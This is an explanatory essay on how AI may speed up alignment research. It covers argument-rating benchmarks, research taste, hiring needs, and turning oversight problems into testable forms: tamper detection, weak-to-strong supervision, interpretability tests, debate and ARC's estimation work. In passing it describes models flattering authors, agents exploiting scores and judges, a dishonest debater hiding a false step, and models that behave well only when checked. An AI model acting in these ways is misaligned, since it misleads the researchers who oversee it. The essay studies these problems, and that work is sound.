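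In August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. The practical ceiling is about 91, because human ratings are noisy and even a perfect judge of arguments would get only about 85 on the largest part, which makes up 60% of the score. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the rating test to start saturating around August 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now also expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If both dates are right, the ability to judge arguments won't lag far behind research taste.

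The index does not yet measure how well models produce arguments. The decision-theory questions have agreed answers, so they are less conceptual than the subject suggests, and Claude Fable 5 already gets 98% of them right. A model could also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could raise its score partly by learning her taste. But where several people rated the same argument, they agreed with each other more than models agreed with them, so the ratings are less likely to be arbitrary.

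One item in the dataset contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Cooper and colleagues report that three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the first premise only states a fact about what Dahlia believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad objection 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. The error is plausible because the objection resembles the standard reply to arguments of this type, and a hurried student might well have accepted it too.

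Models also seem to overrate writing like their own. In tests described in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, scored critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It rated 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. The gap may be partly an artefact, because the dataset's creators deliberately collected model-written critiques that fooled AI judges.

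After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model gave none of these critiques such a high score. One longer training run, on only 262 critiques, halved its ranking errors on critiques it hadn't seen. Most of the improvement in the main experiment remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised phrases. So little data is unlikely to have taught the model philosophy from scratch. More likely, the model could already tell many of the good critiques from the bad ones, but its default way of answering hid this.

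### Counterexamples, and what bad ones cost

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models do this for 20 concepts such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition to handle it, and they repeated the process. For the definition "a game is an activity done for fun", a model suggested a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and everyone accepted the counterexample. In another case, a model claimed that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted this and appealed to developmental psychologists, but four of the five human raters rejected it.

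The five raters (the paper's two authors and three philosophy graduate students) judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples and on average found 32% of them valid. Opus accepted 60%. These figures imply that Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that a rater considered valid and 47% of those that a rater rejected. The ratio of these two rates, *s*/*f*, determines how useful a check is, and here it is only 1.9. Using Opus to filter its own counterexamples would raise the valid share from 32% to 47%.

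The human raters were hardly better as checks on one another. If one rater's verdict counts as correct and another's as the check, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.1. This casts doubt on whether expert judgement can settle these questions, and it makes the model's performance look less bad. However, Opus's mistakes mostly went in one direction. In 96 of its 108 disagreements with a rater, Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it.

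Most of the value came early. By Opus's lenient standard, 69% of first counterexamples were valid, but only 17% to 30% of the sixth through tenth were. Some decline is expected, since a better definition has fewer real counterexamples. But in longer chains that mixed three weaker models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, while their accuracy stopped improving after the second round, which suggests that the models were fixing faults that didn't exist. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same short game, so nobody knows whether philosophers would have done better.

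The main objection to the forecast is that fluent, agreeable models produce plausible errors, which experts have to spend time finding. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At ten minutes each, a theorist who reads model-written objections finds a valid one every 31 minutes on average if 32% are valid, and every 100 minutes if 10% are. Someone who can find a valid objection alone in an hour would therefore save time at 32% and lose time at 10%. These figures apply only if the theorist recognises every bad objection, and accepting one could waste far more than ten minutes.

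Defenders of the forecast can reply that criticism and search are useful even when a model's own ideas are poor. An expert loses ten minutes rejecting a bad objection, with no harm to the argument, and even less time following a reference to an irrelevant paper. People can also often recognise good reasoning that they couldn't have produced. This reply is convincing for search and for the first few objections to a draft. But both are useful because a person can check them quickly, as the argument from checkability would predict. The reply doesn't extend to a long new argument, or to a model's report that it has found no further problems.

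### Being able to do philosophy and doing it

A model that can criticise an argument may still praise it to please its author. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* distinguishes the capability to do philosophy from the disposition to do it. Carlsmith focuses on how people extend concepts such as honesty to unfamiliar cases, by adjusting general principles and intuitions about particular cases until they fit together. Carlsmith calls philosophy "human-like" if people would endorse it on reflection, and avoids the word "correct" because, in ethics especially, there may be no right answer independent of human psychology.

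Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of this kind of philosophy by default, though perhaps not early enough to help with alignment. He thinks it will be harder to make AI disposed to do it. Philosophy may also be harder to evaluate than other conceptual work. Someone training a model to argue about the future of AI can at least have it practise on short-range forecasts and see which come true, whereas ethical claims have no such outcomes to check.

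Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI system can predict that one framing of a question will lead a person to accept a conclusion and another will lead them to reject it. The system can't find out which framing is fair by asking the person, because it would have to frame that question too. A model that summarises a debate for a theorist faces a mild version of this problem whenever it chooses which objection to put first.

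A philosopher writing on the blog Leiter Reports (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, and that enthusiasts for AI have forgotten this. Carlsmith also thinks that ethics may depend on contingent facts about people, but he treats those facts as something an AI could learn. The Leiter Reports writer also complains that functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role, not by what it is made of, is popular again because philosophers are excited about AI. If fashion influences philosophers that much, developers who train models on expert ratings will also train them to follow those fashions.

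The distinction between capability and disposition may explain why test scores rise steadily while theorists still get little from models beyond search. In the tests, models work at maximum effort and give judgements on a detailed scale. In an ordinary conversation, a theorist gets the model's default behaviour, which in Demski's case was to agree. If this explanation is right, better training and prompting could suddenly make models more useful without giving them any new ability. Alternatively, judging a short argument may just be much easier than inventing a good one, in which case theorists will have to wait longer. The results from training Qwen favour the first explanation for criticism, but nobody has yet shown that a better judge can be used to train a better theorist. The researchers who ran the Qwen training expect that a model optimised against such a judge would find ways to exploit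 it.

### Evidence that would favour this forecast

A trial in which the same people do both kinds of work could help decide between the two forecasts. Researchers could recruit people who are about equally experienced in theory and programming, which would address Demski's worry, and randomly give them a current model or an old one for each task. Suppose the current model saved more time on understanding an unfamiliar debate than on running an experiment, and experts who questioned the participants afterwards found that they understood the debate as well as those who had used the old model. That would support the forecast that models will help with reading first.

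Another test is to compare alignment teams that have few chips with teams that have plenty. The practical case implies that AI should help less with experiments when teams have to wait for computing power, but help about the same amount with conceptual work. If teams with few chips gain as much from AI on experiments as well-supplied teams do, waiting for computing power isn't the constraint that this forecast assumes.

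The best evidence that models produce sound new insight would be theorists changing their published positions because of an objection that a model raised and no human critic had made. Other theorists would need to find the objection just as convincing a year later. A long list of such cases would be much stronger evidence than another rise in the index. If models reach the ceiling of the argument-rating test in 2027 while theorists still use them mainly for search and code, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

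## Which human skills become scarce

Whether AI helps first with experiments or with reading, it won't speed up every part of alignment research equally, and the slow parts will limit the rest. A standard argument in economics is that when an input to production becomes cheaper, its complements (which make it more useful) gain value and its substitutes (which do the same job) lose value. When cars became cheap, for example, petrol stations gained business and stables lost it.

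An agent that writes experimental code can do a programmer's work, which makes someone who knows which experiment to run more valuable. Cotton-Barratt applies this to alignment, arguing that if AI automates a lot of experimental work before the rest, work that complements the experiments becomes more urgent. His main example is specifying better metrics for agents to measure or aim at.

The gain in the value of human judgement depends on how easily execution can substitute for it. Suppose research output is √(*E* × *J*), where *E* is execution and *J* is human judgement. A hundredfold increase in execution then makes an extra hour of judgement ten times as valuable. If output were *E* + *J* instead, the extra hour would add no more than before, and it would be expensive compared with an hour of an agent's time. The argument also assumes that judgement stays scarce. If AI supplies judgement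 cheaply too, something else becomes scarce, perhaps chips.

At least five inputs could become the scarce one: conceptual theory, experimental judgement (choosing experiments and learning from them), problem framing, the capacity to review results, and computing power.

### Choosing among a hundred ideas

Suppose a team has 100 ideas for making a model lie less. Five are sound, and one experiment is enough to tell whether an idea is sound. If the team can run only 10 experiments and picks ideas at random, it will find 0.5 sound ideas on average. A colleague with good judgement, whose picks are three times as likely to be sound, would raise that to 1.5. If the team can run 100 experiments, it can test every idea and find all five without the colleague's help.

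| Experiments | Sound ideas found at random | Found with a good judge | Gain from the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 33 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

In the table, the judge's hit rate stays at 15% until the sound ideas run out, which is a generous assumption. The judge at first becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper, consistent with the complement argument. The value the judge adds peaks at about 33 experiments and then falls to zero, because past that point extra experiments substitute for judgement.

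The judge's value also depends on what an experiment costs. A team learns as much from ten well-chosen experiments as from thirty random ones, so the judge saves it twenty. That saves $100 if each experiment costs $5 in computing, which is hardly worth an afternoon of a researcher's time, but $20 million if each is a million-dollar training run.

The August experiments by Chen and colleagues were close to the bottom of the table. The agents could run roughly 150 quick tests per fault, and starting from a human idea didn't help them. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. A team studying those failures could run far fewer tests, so good judgement about which ones to choose would be valuable again.

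Running more experiments doesn't fix a bad benchmark. Suppose 5 of 100 ideas improve the benchmark score, but only one of those 5 also helps with a real system, while with a better benchmark three of the 5 would. A team that tests 10 of the 100 ideas at random finds an average of 0.1 useful ideas with the bad benchmark and 0.3 with the better one. If it tests all 100, it finds 1 or 3, so the better benchmark's advantage grows from 0.2 useful ideas to 2. Making experiments easier to run therefore lowers the value of choosing among ideas that a test can check, but raises the value of choosing what to test for.

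The judge stays useful for longer if the example changes in two ways. First, AI may produce ideas as fast as it runs experiments. With 1,000 ideas, 50 of them sound, and 100 experiments, the judge finds 15 sound ideas and random choice finds 5. Anthropic reports something like this among its staff, who now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. Second, experiments can be wrong. If each unsound idea has a 10% chance of passing, a team that tests all 100 ideas in the original example ends up with 5 sound ones and about 9.5 unsound ones. A team that trusts the judge and stops after 33 ends up with the same 5 sound ideas and about 2.8 unsound ones.

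### Taste or diversity

Wen and colleagues write that if taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". In the example, diversity means that the five sound ideas are somewhere among the hundred, and taste means finding them without testing all the others, so a team that can test all hundred needs only diversity. Wen and colleagues also had reason to distrust their own taste, because their agents succeeded with many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

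Wen and colleagues' development notes suggest that diversity isn't quite enough. Evolutionary search varies existing methods at random, keeps the ones that score well, and can be made to keep its methods varied. But because it uses only scores, it may abandon a promising direction when a method fails due to a wrong training setting. An agent that reads the training logs can find the fault, fix the setting and try again. Wen and colleagues expect more from improving such agents than from evolutionary search. Diagnosing a failed run is part of experimental judgement, so their agents had some judgement as well as variety, without a person supplying it.

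The August results weaken the case for diversity too, since teams that explored more widely didn't score higher. Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that could use a method only if another model rated it novel enough. The rated novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The researchers' own ideas had averaged 36 and 41. The novel methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but in the behavioural audits the novel method for power-seeking did much better than the ordinary one, while the one for sycophancy did worse.

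All of this concerns finding a method to raise a given score, where the example suggests that taste will lose value. Judging whole proposals is harder to replace with experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI-written proposals for experiments as experienced safety researchers do. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance, although both are very good at other work. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

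People's lead on this test is less impressive than it looks. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The benchmark keeps only pairs where they felt confident after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading, and some may have arisen because proposals written by one model in answer to the same question were about equally good. Still, if experts barely agree on ordinary proposals, few of them can judge well enough to triple the hit rate, and an employer would have trouble identifying those few.

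The evidence for human judgement is a little stronger within a project. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons in Anthropic's next-step test, but Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of those comparisons. At those rates, the model would win most comparisons only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The test was in April, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap. Opus 5.5 already outperforms people on problems that a program can score.

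Anthropic takes a middle position. It describes research taste, including knowing which problems matter and which results to trust, as a human advantage "for now", but suggests that AI may fail at it for a while and then become good at it, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that AI research could keep accelerating without better AI taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This describes capabilities research better than alignment research, where a team may not be able to see what has broken.

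### Turning a worry into a question

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, makes the most specific forecast. The paper divides alignment work into four kinds: carrying out specified technical tasks, open-ended technical work, formalisation, and strategic judgement. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to automate nearly all of the specified tasks within 6 to 12 months. Formalisation would remain the main bottleneck for at least 18 months, until about September 2027 or later, and strategic judgement would probably be automated last.

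Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a precise question, which is a large part of problem framing. For example, someone has to define deceptive alignment well enough to trust a test for it, or decide whether a model's "persona" is best described as a cluster in its internal activity, a hidden variable, or a state that the model tends to return to. Three of the five research agendas Africa considers state explicitly that the right precise questions haven't been found. Africa thinks that sparring with a model might make this work about twice as productive. The model can suggest twenty formalisations, but a person would still have to judge which one captures the original worry.

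Some later evidence supports this. Africa was one of the reviewers when Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to answer two open research questions. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) quotes the verdict that the "methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand". The study's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame poor reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea. The cause affects how long the human advantage will last, because developers could probably fix an agent that gets stuck more easily than one that has no good ideas.

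Africa's forecast about theory has also done badly. Africa tentatively expected AI to automate well-specified mathematical and theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning, and concluded that human theorists would remain essential for longer. By November, Claude had proved VP ≠ VNP and, with a mathematician at Anthropic, the Riemann hypothesis. Africa had taken AI's difficulty with theory in early 2026 as a sign of a lasting lag, but proofs are easy to check. Formalisations are harder to check, so the mistake doesn't directly apply to them. But Africa also describes the quantitative evidence about formalisation as thin, and asks readers to suggest a benchmark for it.

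Wen and colleagues' own experiment led them to a similar view, that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) also leaves people to decide which metrics are worth maximising and to interpret surprising results. These writers may agree partly because they have all heard the same argument, but the April experiment independently supports their view. The agents' tricks meant that people had to pay more attention to the measure than to the methods.

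Researchers can frame problems through experiments as well as through abstract thought. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also became hostile to people in unrelated conversations. No benchmark required that experiment. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* uses Evans's research taste as an example of something valuable and hard to copy, and describes his aim as understanding how models learn deeply enough to find problems that others would miss. This kind of experimental judgement, unlike picking from a list of methods, becomes more valuable as experiments become easier to run.

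Conceptual theory gains value in the same way when it changes what people measure or build. A theorist who works out what a test for scheming would have to show gets much more done when AI agents can build the test in a day. Someone whose writing about alignment doesn't affect any experiment or decision gains nothing when experiments become easier to run, however rare their skill is. Anyone whose main skill is proving theorems now competes with AI that is very good at it.

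It is also unclear how much strategic judgement anyone will need. Africa reports that optimists at AI companies claimed it was unnecessary, not that AI could automate it. If several independent lines of ordinary evidence can show that a system is safe, researchers mainly have to collect and weigh them. But people who can judge a difficult argument about what future systems will do are indispensable if the evidence is inconclusive without one. Africa treats this as unresolved, and the example of ten studies that share one assumption is a reason to doubt the optimists.

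### Reviewers and chips

AI can take over part of the reviewing that has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calculated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website if the reviewer had checked every past change. Those bugs had caused visible failures, so the company had a list of what the reviewer should have found, but nobody has a comparable list of the mistakes in alignment arguments.

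In August, Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods. A person would need almost seven working weeks to spend ten minutes on each. But someone who only wants to use the ten winning methods can read those carefully in a few days. Human reviewing therefore becomes scarce mainly where many results matter at once, such as when a company combines a hundred studies into one estimate of whether its next model is scheming.

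Human reviewers can stay useful even after AI reviewers surpass them. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 5% of serious errors. A second copy with the same blind spots misses the same 5%. If a person misses 40%, but their mistakes are independent of the AI's, the two together miss only 2%. The person needs to think differently from the model for this to work, which is a reason for reviewers to form their own view before reading the model's review. It also helps that the person isn't part of the system whose trustworthiness is in question.

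The supply of computing power affects which human skills are worth having. In the example of the hundred ideas, only a team short of chips needs a good judge. A shortage of chips therefore raises the value of experimental judgement, while a surplus raises the value of framing and review. The budget for computing can exceed a researcher's stipend. MATS, a programme that places new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, offers each fellow in its winter 2027 group $24,000 for computing and a $19,200 stipend, though it also pays for food and housing.

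### What employers ask for

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They still mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, people who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more daily experimental work. The interviewees considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They were also short of senior people who could supervise others.

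This is roughly what the complement argument predicts, except that most of it hadn't happened yet. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) also found that most kinds of organisation prioritised Iterators. The switch to Connectors is a forecast by people who know the argument, and the report of the interviews summarises impressions without giving counts. The observation about engineers is more direct evidence. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and built things that someone later had to rewrite.

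Job advertisements provide less clear evidence. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of AI safety and security posts on one job board, up to March 2026. Research skills appeared in 43% of all the posts, but the AI companies asked most often for information security (49%), then software engineering (39%) and research (37%). The job board has no label for taste or framing, so the data can't show whether demand for those skills has risen. They do show that the companies wanted many people for work that appears in none of the five candidates.

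Individual job advertisements from 2026 mostly ask for a mixture of skills. FAR.AI's *Research Lead* (2026) describes someone who sets a team's direction and mentors its members but still writes code and runs experiments. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* lists both fast experimental work and conceptual insight, and says a candidate may excel at only one. Google DeepMind's safety team says it isn't looking for any one type of person. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that more than ten hiring managers struggled to find people who could lead work independently.

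There is some demand for conceptual skill in its own right. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* is a job posting for philosophers to study questions such as what honesty means for a model and what research people can delegate to models. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* lists a job for a researcher on "conceptual reasoning capabilities" at $350,000 to $850,000 a year. The job title and Redwood's existing tests of conceptual reasoning suggest that the researcher would work on AI models' ability to reason conceptually, which would make the researcher's own skill less scarce.

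Taste is also hard to hire for. In 2026 MATS had 393 applicants take a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an applicant whom mentors ranked outscored one they didn't rank about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless test. A composite score for research, technical and personal skills did equally well. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so they probably measure different things. However, mentors' choices aren't the same as later success, and the mentors seem to have known the test scores when they chose.

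Taste may not be a lasting advantage. In the same data, the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI on the test averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.4 average of the applicants it placed in the top group. In mid-2026, an applicant with an AI model could apparently score about as well as the best judges in the pool, though the sample is small and a written exercise is easier than running a research agenda.

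### How long an advantage would last

The available forecasts put most of the change in the next two years. Africa's 18 months end in 2027. Cooper and colleagues expect their argument-rating test to start saturating that year, and the AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in the same year. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account of its own research, gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas but thinks it may not need to.

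If these forecasts are right, Connectors may be in high demand only briefly. The employers MATS interviewed expected the high demand to begin by late 2027, when several forecasters expect AI to match the best researchers' taste. But the forecasts mostly concern taste that somebody can score, so skill at framing alignment problems could stay scarce for longer. The slow progress on judging proposals and the theorists' disappointing experience with models both suggest this, but neither is enough to estimate how much longer.

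People might keep some of this work through comparative advantage, even after AI becomes better at it. Suppose an hour of an agent's time replaces 50 hours of human coding or 2 hours of human framing. If agent time is limited, the agents should code and people should do the framing, even though the agents are better at both. Comparative advantage protects experimental researchers more than theorists, because conceptual work needs so little computing power that a company could let agents do it without giving up many experiments.

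A short window favours skills that people can learn quickly. If a skill gives an advantage for two years, someone who takes 18 months to learn it can use it for six months, while someone who takes three months can use it for 21. This favours experienced researchers who move from running experiments to designing evaluations and checking agents' work. It also helps explain why MATS created a 6-to-24-month residency, which it describes as a programme for experienced people.

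Newcomers have a harder choice, because most researchers probably learned to judge experiments by running them. MATS still advises applicants to improve their machine-learning engineering and programming, and applicants for experimental work take a coding test as well as the test of taste. That advice makes sense even if agents write nearly all the code, as long as newcomers use the training to learn how experiments go wrong. A beginner could predict each result before an agent runs the experiment, look for the flaw before asking a model to find it, and build one small evaluation from start to finish. With cheap agents, a beginner can see the results of more experiments in a month than an earlier student saw in a year, so judgement may take less time to learn.

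## Restating conceptual problems so that they can be checked

Recasting a conceptual problem means restating it so that an experiment, a score or a proof can settle at least part of it. If turning vague worries into precise questions is the scarce skill, as Africa argues, it is most useful when AI can then work on the precise questions. An agent that can't tell a good essay about supervising AI from a bad one may still find a better method of supervision if every attempt gets a score.

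### From a worry to a test

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes the problem of getting a model to report information that its output doesn't reveal. In the post's example, a model predicts camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar makes the camera show an undisturbed vault, the model will correctly predict normal-looking footage, although its internal workings may contain information that the picture is false. The blogger found that the problem made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

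A team recasting the problem should first state the concern in ordinary words, before anyone favours a particular metric. In this case, the concern is that the model has information about the tampering that its overseers lack. The team then chooses a form of the problem that somebody can check. For example, it could simulate thousands of break-ins, record which ones involved tampering, and score a detector on how many of those it flags without raising false alarms. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built tests of roughly this kind.

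Next the team lists what the new form leaves out. The simulation contains only the kinds of tampering its programmers thought of. The programmers also always know the truth, whereas a very capable system may know things that no person does.

The team can then test how well the score matches the concern by scoring solutions it already knows to be good or bad. For example, a detector that measures only the length of a recording should score badly. If it scores 95% because recordings with tampering happen to be longer, the team needs to fix the simulation. The team should run these tests before any agent starts work, because an agent that tries thousands of methods will probably find any remaining gap between the score and the concern.

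### A weak model in place of a human supervisor

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge well unaided. Researchers can study it on today's systems by using a weak supervisor. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues had non-experts answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant, then checked their responses against known answers. The weak-to-strong experiments used a small model as the supervisor instead of a person. Researchers can score the results in both cases because they have the right answers and withhold them from the supervisor.

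This turned a question about future systems into one that short training runs could test, and Wen and colleagues' agents made rapid progress on it. It also gave theorists a problem precise enough for proofs. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong student's errors, which depend mainly on the weak teacher and on what the training rewards. The teacher has to be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and training has to stop before the student learns the teacher's mistakes.

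The restatement leaves out a lot. Burns and colleagues, who proposed it, pointed out that a superhuman model might imitate human errors especially easily because it has read so much human writing. More importantly, the student in these experiments isn't trying to mislead its teacher. A method that filters honest mistakes out of the labels could get a nearly perfect score and still be useless on a model that behaves well only where its teacher can check. In August 2026 Anthropic still listed scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike faults that have public benchmarks.

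### Definitions of a good explanation

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network produces its answers. Plausible explanations are easy to write and hard to refute, so the researchers needed a definition of a good explanation that would rule out bad ones.

Causal abstraction provides such a definition. An algorithm explains a network if changing a quantity inside the network has the same effect as changing the matching quantity in the algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular group of neurons. To test this, a researcher can run the network on 4 + 5 + 6, copy the activity of those neurons, and insert it while the network is working on 1 + 2 + 3. If the explanation is right, the network should answer 12 (9 + 3) instead of 6. A program can repeat the test on thousands of pairs of inputs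 and count the successes. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* credits Geiger and colleagues with developing the theory in 2021 and 2022 from earlier proposals by Beckers and Halpern.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses the fact that an explanation also implies which details don't matter. A program replaces those details with activity from other inputs and measures how much of the network's performance survives:

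recovered share = (*b* − *s*) / (*b* − *m*)

Here *m* is the network's normal error, *s* is its error after the replacements and *b* is the error of a crude baseline. If *m* = 1, *s* = 2 and *b* = 5, the explanation recovers 75% of the performance.

Both tests can reject a bad explanation, and an agent could use either to search for a better one. But both accept some bad explanations. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and the network's answer is 11 before scrubbing and 9 after. The squared error is 1 either way, so the explanation seems perfect even though the network's answer has changed by 2. Comparing the answers before and after scrubbing would fix this.

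A deeper problem with causal abstraction is that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the rule for pairing up their quantities can be arbitrarily complicated. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved this in 2025, and they got perfect scores even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Researchers therefore have to limit how complicated the rule can be, and where to set the limit is partly a conceptual question about what an explanation is. Somebody also has to propose the explanations, and Stanford AI Lab notes that researchers who test the wrong ones may miss structure that is there.

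### Debate as a question about computation

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that AI systems should debate in front of a human judge. They also stated the idea as a problem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In this version, the judge is a program with little computing power, and the question is which problems it can decide correctly by watching two much more powerful programs argue.

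Suppose one debater claims that a calculation with a million steps gives the answer 7, and the judge has time to check only one step. The debater has to state the intermediate result at the halfway point. The opponent then chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this with the disputed half. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, only one step is left after 20 rounds, and the judge checks that step. If 7 is wrong, at least one half contains an error in every round, so an opponent who knows the calculation can always lead the judge to a false step.

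The original theory let the debaters use unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) recounts how Barnes showed in 2020 that the existing rules would fail for debaters with equal but limited computing power. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into, say, a thousand plausible parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. The honest opponent may know there is an error but can only guess where it is, with a one in a thousand chance of being right.

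Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded by changing the question. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), they required that an honest debater with limited computing power be able to beat a dishonest one with unlimited power, while the judge asks for human judgement only a few times. This requirement makes precise the hope that debate can make it easier to tell the truth than to lie. It also means the method works for fewer problems, as they acknowledge in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

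The 2025 method covers more problems. One side breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second side no longer has to find the flaw. This works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that tiny changes in those probabilities don't change it much. An argument that needs a thousand independent steps to be true isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 37%. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* focused on stability and equated it with fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs alter its output.

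In eight years, an informal proposal became a series of theorems, each of which clearly specifies the arguments it covers. AI could presumably help a lot with the next ones. But the theorems treat human judgement as an oracle that answers small questions, either correctly or with known probabilities. They don't show that people answer small questions reliably, or that an argument about whether a model is scheming can be split into such questions.

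### Explanation as an estimation problem

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, published the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. It has since moved to questions with clearer answers. For example, one can estimate the chance that a network does something catastrophic by running it on random inputs, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is about how to do this more efficiently.

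Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Someone testing random inputs would need around 10¹⁸ to see one case, but could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million inputs in total.

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. Its matching sampling principle is, roughly, that every network's structure has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling could in the same time. Under the first wording, the "explanation" could simply state the answer, so ARC changed the principle to require one explanation to work for a large range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

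The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. The working rule is that the algorithm must never assume a network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with 100-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no explanation for the 1s gives 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically 0. Refusing to extrapolate makes more sense for a system that might behave well only when it is being tested, though it seems perverse in this example.

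ARC has had the most success with networks whose weights are random. A single neuron might pass on its input if the input is positive and otherwise output 0. If the input follows a standard bell curve, a short calculation gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 inputs to get within about 0.001 of this. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends such calculations to a whole network. Its method tracks, layer by layer, the neurons' average activity, how their activity varies together and how far its distribution departs from a bell curve. The paper proves that, for networks of fixed depth and small enough errors, this method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling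 by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

ARC then turned the problem into a contest with cash prizes. It encouraged contestants to use language models, because it now seemed possible to make progress on some of its core problems by improving a score. ARC also expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic, but in the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, the best methods were mostly variations on sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced that the second phase would use networks four times as wide and half as deep, to make ARC's kind of method more competitive.

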